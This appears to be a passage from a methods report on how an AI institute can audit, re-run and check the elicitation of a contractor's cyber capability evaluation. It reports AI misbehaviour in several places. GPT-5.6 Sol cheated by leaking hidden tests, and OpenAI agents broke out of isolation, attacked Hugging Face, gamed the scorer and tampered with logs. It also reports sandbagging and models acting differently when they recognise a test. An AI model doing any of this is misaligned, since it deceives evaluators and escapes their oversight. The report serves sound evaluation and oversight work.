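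Refusals are also easy to recognise. Kirgis and colleagues used their scanners for a harder judgement, whether a failure was the model's fault or the task's. Measured against the researchers' own labels, GPT-5 had a precision of 66% and a recall of 92%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 73% and 96%. Both found nearly all the faulty tasks but flagged many sound ones as faulty. The human labels were open to dispute too. A team at Amazon had checked the same 50 tasks by hand, and the two teams agreed on 41.

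A scanner's precision also depends on how common the fault is. Suppose the institute tests a cheating scanner on 100 old transcripts, half of them with cheating. It flags 45 of the 50 cheating runs and 5 of the 50 honest ones. The institute then uses it on the contractor's 60 successes, 8 of which involve cheating, and it makes errors at the same rates:

| | Labelled test set | The contractor's 60 successes |
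|---|---|---|
| Cheating runs | 50 | 8 |
| Honest runs | 50 | 52 |
| Cheating runs flagged | 45 | 7 |
| Honest runs flagged | 5 | 5 |
| Precision | 90% | 58% |
| Recall | 90% | 88% |

Five of the scanner's twelve flags are now false alarms, although the scanner is no worse than before. In a test of 10,000 runs where 30 (0.3%) involved cheating, it would flag 27 of the cheating runs and about 1,000 honest ones. So if a contractor reports a scanner's precision, the institute should ask how common the fault was in the labelled set.

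Reading the twelve flagged transcripts would take the analyst six hours. She would clear the five honest runs, confirm seven cases of cheating, and correct the total to 53 successes. To find the eighth case, she would have to read some of the 48 successful transcripts that the scanner did not flag, and a random half of them would give her an even chance of finding it. With so few successes, it is better to read all 60, which would take 30 hours and which two specialists could finish in two days. The scanner would save more time on the 140 failures.

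Critics object that scanners reproduce the original problem, since the institute now has to evaluate the scanner. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a model can be good at spotting one behaviour in a transcript even if it would fail the task itself. The refusal results support this better than the airline results do. A person can check a flag in minutes if the scanner cites the message it relies on, so false alarms take time but need not corrupt the result. Missed cases are the bigger danger, and the institute learns about them only by reading some unflagged transcripts.

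### What cheating does to a result

After finding the cheating runs, the institute has to decide how to count them. METR (2026) faced this choice in June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR uses more than 100 coding tasks, which take a person from a few minutes to a day.

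GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of scaffold. In one case, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer. The table sets METR's estimates beside the invented case:

| Treatment of cheating runs | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% confidence interval | Invented case |
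|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 52 of 200 (26.0%) |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 52 of 192 (27.1%) |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given | 60 of 200 (30.0%) |

METR does not regard any of its three figures as a robust measurement. The estimate depends heavily on the longest tasks, and without the cheating runs METR had no data for several of them. A plain success rate is less sensitive, so eight cheating runs move the invented result by only four points. That could still change whether the model exceeds the 25% threshold for extra safeguards used earlier, which it does with 52 successes but not with 49.

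METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, as does CAISI's new rule for CVE-Bench. This keeps a model from raising its score by breaking the rules, but it may understate dangerous capabilities, because a model that found a shortcut on its first attempt might also have been able to solve the item properly. The institute should publish the results under each way of counting cheating and, if it has time, close the loophole and run those items again.

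Since the time horizon was of little use, METR judged the model's abilities from benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. That may well be right, but an outside evaluation is much less valuable if the evaluator has to rely on the developer's figures. UK AISI cites the case as one in which cheating seriously affected an evaluation, and warns that the extra checking slows down its own results. The institute reads transcripts by hand for every capability result it publishes, and another institute should have a reason for accepting less from a contractor.

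### Reading another organisation's logs

METR has also reviewed logs from tests it did not run. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while working on ExploitGym, a cyber benchmark. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that METR took no payment. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and 700 of them had joined the attack.

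The outsiders' reading of the transcripts changed the explanation for the break-in. OpenAI had said that its agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported. The investigators found that the agents had developed a cheat for the whole benchmark within four hours and then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept such cheats, as Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, wrote in a summary under the same title. OpenAI's account would lead a developer to lock away the answers, but if the investigators are right, the developer would also have to protect the scorer.

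Even if all three investigators worked eight hours on each of the six days, they had only 144 hours between them. Reading one transcript for each of the 1,200 agents, at half an hour per transcript, would have taken 600 hours. So they had to choose which transcripts to read, and could easily have missed something that only a few agents did.

Some of the records were unreliable. Greenblatt writes that the agents tried to tamper with logs, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. A reviewer in a similar position needs a second record that the model couldn't reach, such as the gateway's record of calls.

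OpenAI also defined the period under investigation, 7 to 13 July, and could remove information from the report. METR states that, apart from the removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report still found these terms far too restrictive, and wanted the kind of access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates accidents in the US. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar weakness, because OpenAI had to approve the post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

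An institute that pays a contractor can negotiate better terms than METR had. It can insist on a list of every run and choose which transcripts to read, because a "representative" sample picked by the contractor would mostly reflect the contractor's view of what is representative.

### Hidden reasoning and models that recognise a test

A transcript often lacks the model's reasoning, and reviewers can't rely on asking the model instead. In UK AISI's cheating study, models did not reliably admit what they had done, and described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.7 decides how much reasoning to write down, and rarely wrote any for the action that broke the rules. Other models wrote about whether a step would be cheating and then took it anyway.

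Reviewers can detect most cheating from the model's commands alone. When GPT-5 fetched a published solution and searched it for the secret string, CAISI could see both steps in the tool calls. Reasoning matters more when a model does badly on purpose (sandbagging), because a reviewer would otherwise see only wrong answers. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which o3 reasoned that doing too well in physics would count against it, so it should answer incorrectly.

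A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. Scout's scanner for this can find cases where a model mentions the evaluation, but a model can recognise a test without saying so. Dubois and colleagues list how best to detect this recognition as an open question. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason a good deal about its test environment. It found the openness of the model's misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. METR might worry more if a later model appeared much better behaved, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. METR adds that traditional pre-release tests cannot settle this, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

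The analyst in the invented case has no such access. If she finds eight cases of cheating, she can report them as confirmed, along with how many transcripts she and her colleagues read in full and whether they could see the model's reasoning. She can report only that nobody found anything wrong with the other 52 successes, not that they were free of cheating.

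## Re-running a selection of the tests

An analyst who has counted, re-scored and read the contractor's 200 runs knows only what happened on the contractor's machines. Re-running some of the tests can expose problems that leave no trace in the logs, such as a contractor leaving out genuine runs that failed. A contractor that made ten attempts at each item and delivered only the best five could report a 60% success rate for a model that succeeds in 30% of runs. If the institute picks ten items at random and runs each five times, it should get about 15 successes where the contractor reported about 30. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that wide. However, a re-run can't expose a fault that affects both sets of runs, such as a test item with no solution.

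There are no public rules for re-running a contractor's tests. The procedure suggested here draws on Inspect's documentation, guidance from the international network of AI institutes, and joint tests by the network's members.

### Exact repeats and repeats with other tools

The institute can repeat the contractor's test exactly, with the same items, scaffold, scorer and settings, to check whether the result holds up when different people run the test on different machines. Or it can keep the items and use its own scaffold or scorer, to check whether the result depends on the contractor's tools. A difference in results is much harder to interpret in the second case.

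In late 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes all tested the open model Llama 3.1 405B on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions without an answer. Each institute wrote its own prompt. The model scored 73.3 out of 100 in the UK's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in the US institute's (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The US team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time improving the prompt. All three scores were legitimate measurements of the same model. If an institute re-ran a contractor's test with its own prompt and got a score nine points higher, it would not know whether the contractor had made a mistake or had just written a plainer prompt.

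The exact repeat should therefore come first. If its result is close to the contractor's, the institute can then change the scaffold and attribute most of any new difference to that change.

### Setting up the re-run

The institute can make several decisions before it sees any results. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the network's guidance for outside evaluators, recommends "preregistration". Evaluators write down, review and approve their experiments and a draft of the report before they start work on the model. For a re-run, the steps might be:

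1. Decide how many items to re-run, how to choose them, how many attempts to make, how to count errors, and how large a difference to tolerate.
2. Choose the items only after the contractor has delivered its logs, so that it can't take extra care over those items.
3. Export the settings from the contractor's log.
4. Ask the developer to confirm in writing that the institute's key reaches the same version of the model, with the same safeguards switched on or off.
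5. Make one attempt at two or three items, to find out whether the sandboxes start and the log is complete.
6. Start the full set as new runs, in an empty log folder.
7. Compare the results item by item as well as in total.

For the third step, the export command from the log audit works again, and UK AISI documents a second command that starts an evaluation from the exported file:

```
inspect log export-config contractor.eval > run.yaml
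inspect eval --run-config run.yaml
```

The analyst should read the file before she uses it, because it repeats the contractor's choices. If it contains the contractor's address for reaching the model, she has to replace it with the institute's own. She also has to limit the run to the chosen items. The file holds only settings, so she still needs the contractor's code and sandbox files in the versions the contractor used.

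The fourth step can prevent a re-run. Developers often keep changing a model until its release, so the version the contractor tested may no longer be available. The institute would then be testing a different model on different machines, and couldn't tell which change had affected the result. It should ask the developer at the start to keep the tested version running for the full ten days.

Inspect also has a command called `inspect eval-retry`, which is unsuitable for this check because it reuses the contractor's results. It is designed to finish an evaluation that failed partway, so it keeps the completed runs and repeats only the others. If ten of the contractor's 200 runs had crashed, the new log would contain 190 of the contractor's own runs and ten fresh ones. The two results would agree closely because they shared those 190 runs, whatever the quality of the test. The command also carries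 the same security risk as re-scoring, so UK AISI warns users to retry only logs they trust.

### Why honest runs differ

Two careful organisations can run the same test on the same model and get different results. One reason is that a language model picks each word partly at random. In a long cyber task, a different first command can lead the model to a different part of the system, and errors from its tools can make the two runs differ even more.

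*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often repeated attempts at the same item give different outcomes. Government institutes tested two open models, E and F, on two public sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and Intercode, with ten attempts at each item. On Intercode, which has 79 items, Model E had both successes and failures on 49% of the items, and Model F on 57%. If a contractor's single success on such an item becomes a failure in the re-run, the institute learns almost nothing from the difference.

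A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words. Setting it to zero reduces the variation but doesn't remove it. The company that serves the model may process several requests together, and the grouping can change the output, according to NAAIMES.

When the institutes raised the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%, while Model F's changed much less. (The report's closing summary swaps the two models, contradicting its detailed results.) An analyst who overlooks the temperature setting could mistake its effect for a fault in the contractor's work.

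Besides replacing the version behind a name, the provider may reduce without notice how much text the model can process, or store the model's numbers less precisely to save computing power. NAAIMES advises evaluators to compare a few results with published scores from the developer or others, and to investigate large differences. An unreleased model may have no published scores, so the institute may have only the contractor's results for comparison.

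Hagar protects his audits of AI agents against such changes by running the conditions in random order, so that an update halfway through doesn't affect only one of them. An institute can't mix its runs with those a contractor made last month, but it can ask the contractor to repeat a few items during the re-run to check whether the contractor still gets its old result.

Sandboxes also change, which can affect the results of a re-run. Both models failed item 7 of Intercode on all ten attempts. In the transcript that Seah and colleagues examined, the model tried to download a file but the sandbox could not find the address, although the file opened in a web browser. The same model might have solved the item on a network with different settings. A keyword search found signs of environment faults in 13% of Model E's failed runs and 40% of Model F's. The models could still have solved those items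 by other routes, so the faults may not explain all of the failures.

When a language model judges the runs, its scoring adds variation to the results. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* compared two judging models with human annotators on tests covering fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It reports that one judge disagreed with the humans in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%, usually because the judges were too lenient. If the contractor and the institute use different judges, both judges should score the same transcripts before anyone concludes that the tested model behaved differently.

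### How much a small re-run can establish

In the invented case, the institute chooses ten items and runs each five times. The contractor had 15 successes in its 50 runs on those items (30%), and the institute gets 22 (44%). The gap is 14 points, and its standard error is a measure of how far chance would typically move it:

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 50 + 0.44 × 0.56 / 50) ≈ 0.096, or 9.6 points

This formula treats all 100 runs as independent. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the gap, from −5 to +33 points. The results are compatible with no real difference, and also with the model succeeding twice as often for the institute as for the contractor, so the institute has neither found a fault nor confirmed the 30%.

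An evaluator can plan for this by calculating the power of a comparison, which is the chance that it detects a real gap of a given size. To detect a true difference between 30% and 44% with 80% power, each side needs about 180 runs. The table gives the chances for several designs, again on the assumption that the runs are independent:

| Re-run | Contractor's runs on the same items | Institute's runs | Standard error | Chance of detecting a true 14-point gap |
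|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 items, 5 attempts each | 50 | 50 | 9.6 points | 31% |
| 10 items, 10 attempts each | 50 | 100 | 8.2 points | 40% |
| 20 items, 5 attempts each | 100 | 100 | 6.8 points | 54% |
| 40 items, 5 attempts each | 200 | 200 | 4.8 points | 83% |

An institute that can do 100 runs should therefore spread them over 20 items. With ten items, it would have only 50 of the contractor's runs to compare with, and even an unlimited number of new attempts would raise the chance of detecting the gap to just 58%. The joint exercise supports this, as Seah and colleagues found that the uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

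Smaller differences would take too many runs to detect. Each side would need about 1,400 runs to distinguish true rates of 30% and 35% with the same power. If an institute asks for extra safeguards at a success rate of 25%, it can't use a re-run to determine whether the true rate is 24% or 26%.

These figures should also determine the tolerated difference. With ten items and five attempts at each, an honest contractor would exceed a ten-point limit more than a quarter of the time. For evaluators with little time, the French institute INESIA suggests a better starting point, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises as first asking which results would change the next step. Both 30% and 44% are above the 25% threshold, so the institute would ask for safeguards either way. If the re-run had produced eight successes (16%),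 the gap would have been just as wide, but the result would have fallen below the threshold and the institute would have had much more reason to look for the cause.

### Comparing item by item

The standard error of 9.6 points does not account for both sides having run the same ten items. An item's difficulty moves both totals in the same direction, so differences in difficulty contribute little to the gap. An analyst can therefore pair the results by subtracting the contractor's success rate from the institute's for each item, and then work with the ten differences.

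The table shows two ways in which the re-run could have reached 22 successes:

| Item | Contractor | Re-run A | Re-run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 15 of 50 | 22 of 50 | 22 of 50 |

The paired standard error is the standard deviation of the ten differences divided by the square root of ten. In re-run A it is 6.7 points, well below 9.6. The 95% interval for the gap is about −1 to +29 points, so a real difference is likely but not certain.

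In re-run B, the paired standard error is 9.9 points, slightly more than the simple formula gives, because the attempts are clustered by item. All five attempts at item 7 changed from failure to success, probably because they had something in common, such as a working download. They therefore count as only one piece of evidence about the other 30 items.

Yet re-run B gives the analyst a better lead in the results for item 7, which the totals alone would not show. The model failed the item in all five of the contractor's attempts and solved it in all five of the institute's. If its chance of solving the item had been the same on both sides, the probability of that result would have been at most 1 in 1,024. Even allowing for ten items and for changes in either direction, a reversal like that would occur by chance in no more than about 2% of re-runs.

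Seah and colleagues report that Model F solved about 8% of the Cybench items, with a standard deviation of 2.0 to 2.4 points between attempts. The simple formula, which treats all 40 items as equally hard, predicts about 4.3 points. The model's overall rate varied less than that because it solved some items often and most of them never.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", its performance on the wider population of similar questions. The usual error bars are too wide for benchmark accuracy because they include uncertainty about which questions the test contained. An institute is concerned with benchmark accuracy when it re-runs all 40 items to check the contractor's 30%, but it needs generalized accuracy, with the wider error bars,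 when it uses that figure to judge how dangerous the model is.

UK AISI built HiBayES, a statistical tool for data with several layers, such as attempts within items and items within benchmarks. It was announced in May 2025, according to UK AISI's *Science of Evaluations*. HiBayES fits a hierarchical model, which estimates each item's success rate partly from that item's own runs and partly from the pattern across all items, so five lucky attempts at one item have less influence. In the joint exercise, an analysis with HiBayES found that the choice of benchmark affected the success rate more than anything else. Changing the prompt or removing a tool had no significant effect.

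An analyst could compare a contractor with an institute by adding a term to the statistical model for who ran the test and letting its effect vary by item. There is no public example of an institute doing this. With only ten items, the result would also depend heavily on the model's assumptions, so she should start with the plain table.

### Choosing the items

If an institute chooses which runs to check at random, it can calculate its chance of catching a common fault. If 5% of runs have a fault that a reviewer would recognise, checking 59 runs at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, because the chance of missing them all is 0.95^59, or just under 5%. In a batch of 200 runs with ten faulty ones, 51 checks are enough for the same chance.

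That calculation suits transcript reading, where each check covers a different run. For re-runs, it overstates the chance of finding a problem, because 50 runs on ten items give the institute only ten chances to pick a faulty item. If two of the 40 items (also 5%) behave differently on the contractor's machines, a random sample of ten will include at least one of them only 44% of the time. To reach 95%, the institute would have to re-run 31 items.

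An institute is more likely to find problems if it re-runs items on which something already looks wrong. For example, the contractor may have edited the score, the transcripts may contain tool errors, or the model may have solved a very hard item after failing easier ones. Items that measure the most dangerous skills are also worth re-running. But if an institute picks ten of 40 items this way, it can't apply the result to the other 30, because it chose the ten for being unusual.

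Choosing items by score can make accurate results look wrong. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of solving each item in a group on any given attempt. By luck, it will solve about 8% of them on all five attempts. If the institute re-runs only those items, the model will average three successes out of five, and the contractor will seem to have inflated its result. Re-running only items that the model never solved has the opposite effect. It is safer to choose items based on suspicious details in the transcripts than on high or low scores.

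With 100 runs available, the institute could reasonably test 15 random items and five suspicious ones, keeping the results for each group separate. It uses the random group to estimate the overall gap. The institute can draw this group with a short program and save the seed, the number that starts the random draw, so that the contractor can later confirm that nobody picked the items by hand.

The selection also affects how long the re-run takes. In the joint exercise, failed runs typically took 3 to 15 times as long as successful ones, so a selection full of items the model never solves could still be running when the ten days are over. The contractor's log lists how long each run took, so the analyst can estimate the total before she starts.

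### What institutes found when they tested the same model

The best public example of several institutes checking one result comes from the 2024 pilot that also produced the SQuAD2.0 scores. The US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the US and Singapore teams used the same examples. Their results still differed by more than five points.

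The teams then shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the difference to limits on the length of the model's answers and to the code that extracted the final number from each one. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the US institute's 96.4% and the UK's 94.8%.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes concluded that small differences in method can have a large effect. The pilot also shows the value of a second result, because anyone who saw only the 89.9% score would have had little reason to doubt it. But a cyber test has far more parts that can differ than this pilot, which used school problems with a single correct number as the answer and a model that used no tools.

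Later joint exercises had other aims. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, reports that the second examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third included the cyber tests on Cybench and Intercode, which the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). They agreed on a common set-up, then each varied different settings to see which mattered. The exercise studied testing methods and did not measure how closely the three institutes agree on the same items.

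Research on agent benchmarks has also begun to cover repeated runs. Researchers at Princeton University have studied how reliable AI agents are and sent their findings to NIST as comments on its draft guidance. Such work can help an institute estimate how much one model's results will vary between runs. It is less useful for predicting how much two organisations' results will differ, because their code, machines and access to the model also differ.

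The public record therefore contains no normal range for the gap between a contractor's cyber result and an institute's re-run. An institute that re-ran a few items from every contract could build its own range over time and use that, rather than a guess, to set the tolerated difference.

### Tracing a disagreement

If the gap is too large to ignore, the institute and the contractor have to find the cause, starting with steps that don't require running the model. They compare the two settings files line by line. Each side then applies its own scorer to the other's transcripts. If the verdicts change, differences between the scorers account for at least part of the gap. They should also read the transcripts of the items whose results differ most, as the three institutes did with GSM8K.

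If the cause is still unclear, they can swap one component at a time and run the test again. Hagar designs his experiments in this way, with a fixed baseline and conditions that each change one part of it. For item 7 in re-run B, the model failed all five attempts on the contractor's systems and succeeded in all five on the institute's. The sequence might be:

| The institute runs item 7 five times with | Successes | What follows |
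|---|---|---|
| Its own set-up again | 5 | The new result wasn't a fluke, and the model hasn't changed since the first re-run |
| The contractor's key to the model | 5 | The contractor's access to the model is not the cause |
| The contractor's sandbox network settings | 0 | The network settings are the likely cause |
| Its own network settings again | 5 | The result changes back, which supports that explanation |

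This takes 20 runs on a single item, perhaps a day's work. Five attempts per step are enough because the difference is so large. In re-run A, where several items each changed a little, each swap would need far more runs to show an effect, and the institute would be unlikely to finish within ten days. It would do better to report the contractor's result and its own side by side, with the number of runs and the interval for the gap.

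Sometimes no single swap explains the difference because it depends on two components together. For example, a new prompt may help only if the model also has enough turns to follow it. In that case, the teams can change the institute's set-up to match the contractor's one part at a time, keeping each swap, until the result changes.

Once they know the cause, they still have to decide which result is right. If the item was supposed to let the model download a file and the contractor's network blocked it, the institute's five successes should stand. If the item was supposed to be offline, the model may have downloaded a published solution in the institute's runs, and the contractor's five failures are the better measurement. They should be able to tell which case applies from the item's agreed network setting and the transcripts.

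The same fault may have affected items that the institute did not re-run. The analyst can search all 200 of the contractor's transcripts for the failed download, and the contractor can repair any affected items and re-run all five attempts at each. If there is no time for that, the institute can report two overall rates, 30% using the contractor's result for item 7 and 32.5% (65 of 200) using the institute's result.

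## Reviewing whether the contractor got the model's best performance

Even if the institute re-runs the contractor's tests exactly and gets 30% again, both results may be far below what the model can achieve. For example, if the contractor's scaffold cuts the output of every command to its first 50 lines, a vulnerable service listed on line 80 of a network scan never reaches the model. The model will miss that service in every run, including the institute's.

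A low score of this kind is dangerous because people may read it as evidence that the model is safe. An official who sees that a model solves 10% of the items may not require extra safeguards, while a criminal with better software gets the same model to solve 40%.

Weak elicitation mostly lowers scores, so it matters most when a result falls just below a threshold. In the invented case, the model's 30% score already exceeds the 25% threshold at which the institute asks for extra safeguards. But if the institute would also advise the developer to delay the release at 40%, it needs to know whether 30% is close to the best the model can do.

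No institute is known to have published a procedure for reviewing a contractor's elicitation. AISI has described how it does its own.

### How AISI runs elicitation experiments

In July 2025, AISI standardised the practice of its research teams, whose methods had been inconsistent and hard to transfer between models and tasks. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. NAAIMES drew on AISI's protocol for its own advice on dividing up the test items. An experiment that follows both would go roughly like this:

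1. **Set a baseline.** The team chooses a plain set-up to measure improvements against, and decides how it will analyse the results.
2. **Divide the items.** Two to five items are for exploring by hand. Another 70–80% are for tuning, and the team doesn't look at the remaining 20–30% until the tuning is over.
3. **Run a pilot.** A small trial shows whether the experiment works at all.
4. **Fix the worst failures.** The team looks for glaring problems, such as a model that misuses its tools.
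5. **Vary the set-up.** The team can ask the model to plan or to break the task into parts, add tools, or build a better scaffold. It can also generate several answers and choose the best, or have several copies of the model criticise each other's work.
6. **Measure the gain.** The team runs the baseline and the final set-up on the held-back items and compares the two.
7. **Report everything.** AISI's researchers use a common format and include changes that didn't help. NAAIMES wants a record of each change, the reason for it and its effect.

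The division in step 2 suits large benchmarks better than the 40 invented items. The contractor might explore with three, tune on 28 and have nine left for the final test. Five attempts at each of the nine would give 45 runs, and a success rate of 30% would have a margin of error of at least 13 points either way. NAAIMES calls the percentages in that division a rule of thumb. The contractor would do better to tune on other items, such as public ones or leftovers from earlier work, and keep all 40 for the final test.

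If the contractor tuned on the 40 items themselves, the score could even be too high. An engineer who reads the failed runs might notice that three servers keep the secret string in a backup folder and add "check the backups" to the prompt, a hint that a real attacker wouldn't get. The institute should ask which items the contractor's staff looked at before settling on the final prompt.

AISI describes elicitation as partly a craft and treats some of its advice as norms that are still changing. A contractor can follow every step AISI recommends and still write a poor scaffold.

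### What a higher token limit does

The token limit is one of the easiest settings to change, and AISI has measured its effect. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes how AISI and Irregular each ran some of their private cyber tests with unusually high limits, which were 50 million tokens per run at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. They compared models released before November 2025 with models released that month. To keep long runs from filling the context window, AISI used "compaction", which condenses the earlier part of a run so that the model can continue.

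Each doubling of the token limit raised success rates by about the same number of percentage points, and newer models gained more than older ones. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI warns that it had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely, and that it couldn't fully separate the scaffold's effect from the model's.

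A later, larger study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), covers up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the token limit from one million to ten million improved performance by about 25% on two sets of programming tasks. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual limit. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for instance by testing whether an exploit runs. A tight limit is therefore more likely to lower a contractor's cyber score than its score on medical questions.

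Longer tasks also need more tokens. AISI compared the tokens models used with the time a skilled person needs on 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. Models used thousands of tokens on tasks that take a person a minute, and millions on tasks that take an hour. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones an institute worries about most. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours for one of its simulated network attacks, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

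The token limit also changes the conclusions. With 2.5 million tokens, the leading models had an 80% chance of completing cyber tasks that take a skilled person roughly two hours. With 50 million tokens, that task length rose to 14 hours. Even very high limits may be too low, since Anthropic's Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100 million tokens that AISI allowed it on simulated networks.

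An analyst can look for this problem in the token counts of the logs she already has. Suppose the contractor set a limit of 2.5 million. She counts how many of the 60 successes would have remained under lower limits:

| Limit | Successes in 200 runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.625 million tokens | 30 | 15.0% |
| 1.25 million tokens | 45 | 22.5% |
| 2.5 million tokens | 60 | 30.0% |

The last doubling of the token limit added 15 successes, as many as the one before, so the 30% is a lower bound. If the pattern continued, five million tokens would give 37.5% and ten million would give 45%, above the institute's 40% mark. This is only a projection, and AISI is still developing methods to predict the results of larger runs from smaller ones, but it gives the institute a good reason to ask for a few runs with a higher limit. If all 60 successes had come before one million tokens, a higher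 limit would probably have changed little.

Cost rarely justifies a low token limit. AISI's runs with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At the average price, 200 runs would cost about $2,000, a small fraction of the value of the British contracts. Time may be a bigger obstacle, because long runs need stable sandboxes and the institute has only ten days.

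Irregular suggests choosing a token limit by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. As the limit rises, this figure falls at first because more runs succeed, then rises once most of the extra tokens go to runs that still fail. AISI recommends looking for the lowest point. This avoids waste but doesn't show the model's best performance. An attacker who wants to get into one particular bank may be willing to pay ten times as much per success.

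### What the software around the model does

A scaffold can matter even more than the token limit. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests, published two very different scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same benchmark. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two scaffolds, which ARC Prize calls "harnesses", at several levels of reasoning effort:

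| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction for long games. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

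OpenAI had found the cause in July, when its older GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the benchmark. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official software discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in better scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra also show a large gain.

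ARC Prize nevertheless treats only the Standard result as a like-for-like comparison between models, because every developer's model gets the same minimal software. The Provider Adapter measures a model together with the features its developer built for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports, including TNW's own, missed this distinction when they compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

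An institute that wants to know how dangerous a model is should care more about the higher score, since attackers will use whatever software works best. It still needs a common scaffold to find out whether this year's model is more capable than last year's. NAAIMES similarly says that evaluators should always score answers the same way, but that a prompt that doesn't suit a model reveals little about what the model could do. In the contract, the institute can ask for one run with its fixed scaffold and another with the best set-up the contractor can find.

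The same fault could easily occur on cyber items, although the size of the gain there can't be inferred from the gain on puzzle games. A model that loses its reasoning after every command may retry a password it ruled out an hour earlier. The analyst can read the scaffold's code to see what the model retains between commands.

### What to ask the contractor for

The checklist below is inferred from the work of AISI, NAAIMES and ARC Prize.

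| What to review | Evidence to ask for | Reason to doubt the score |
|---|---|---|
| Model variant and safeguards | The developer's written confirmation of the version, which safeguards were on, and any attempts to bypass them | The contractor tested with safeguards that a capable attacker could get around |
| Prompts | Every version tried, with its results, and the items used for tuning | The contractor reused a prompt written for an older model |
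| Tools | A list of tools and the share of calls that returned an error | A human expert would need a tool that the model didn't have |
| Scaffold | The code, including how it shortens long conversations and whether it keeps the model's reasoning | The scaffold discards reasoning or the oldest messages |
| Token limits, time limits and reasoning effort | Tokens used in each run, and the number of failures that reached a limit | Successes were still arriving close to the limit |
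| Attempts per item | The result of every attempt and the rule for combining them | The report gives an average, but the threat is an attacker who needs only one success |
| Refusals | A count for each item, from scanners or from reading, and the results of any rewording | Refusals cluster on the most dangerous items |
| Other evaluators' scores | The developer's and other evaluators' results, with their settings, and a run of an older public model in the contractor's set-up | The older model scores well below its published results |
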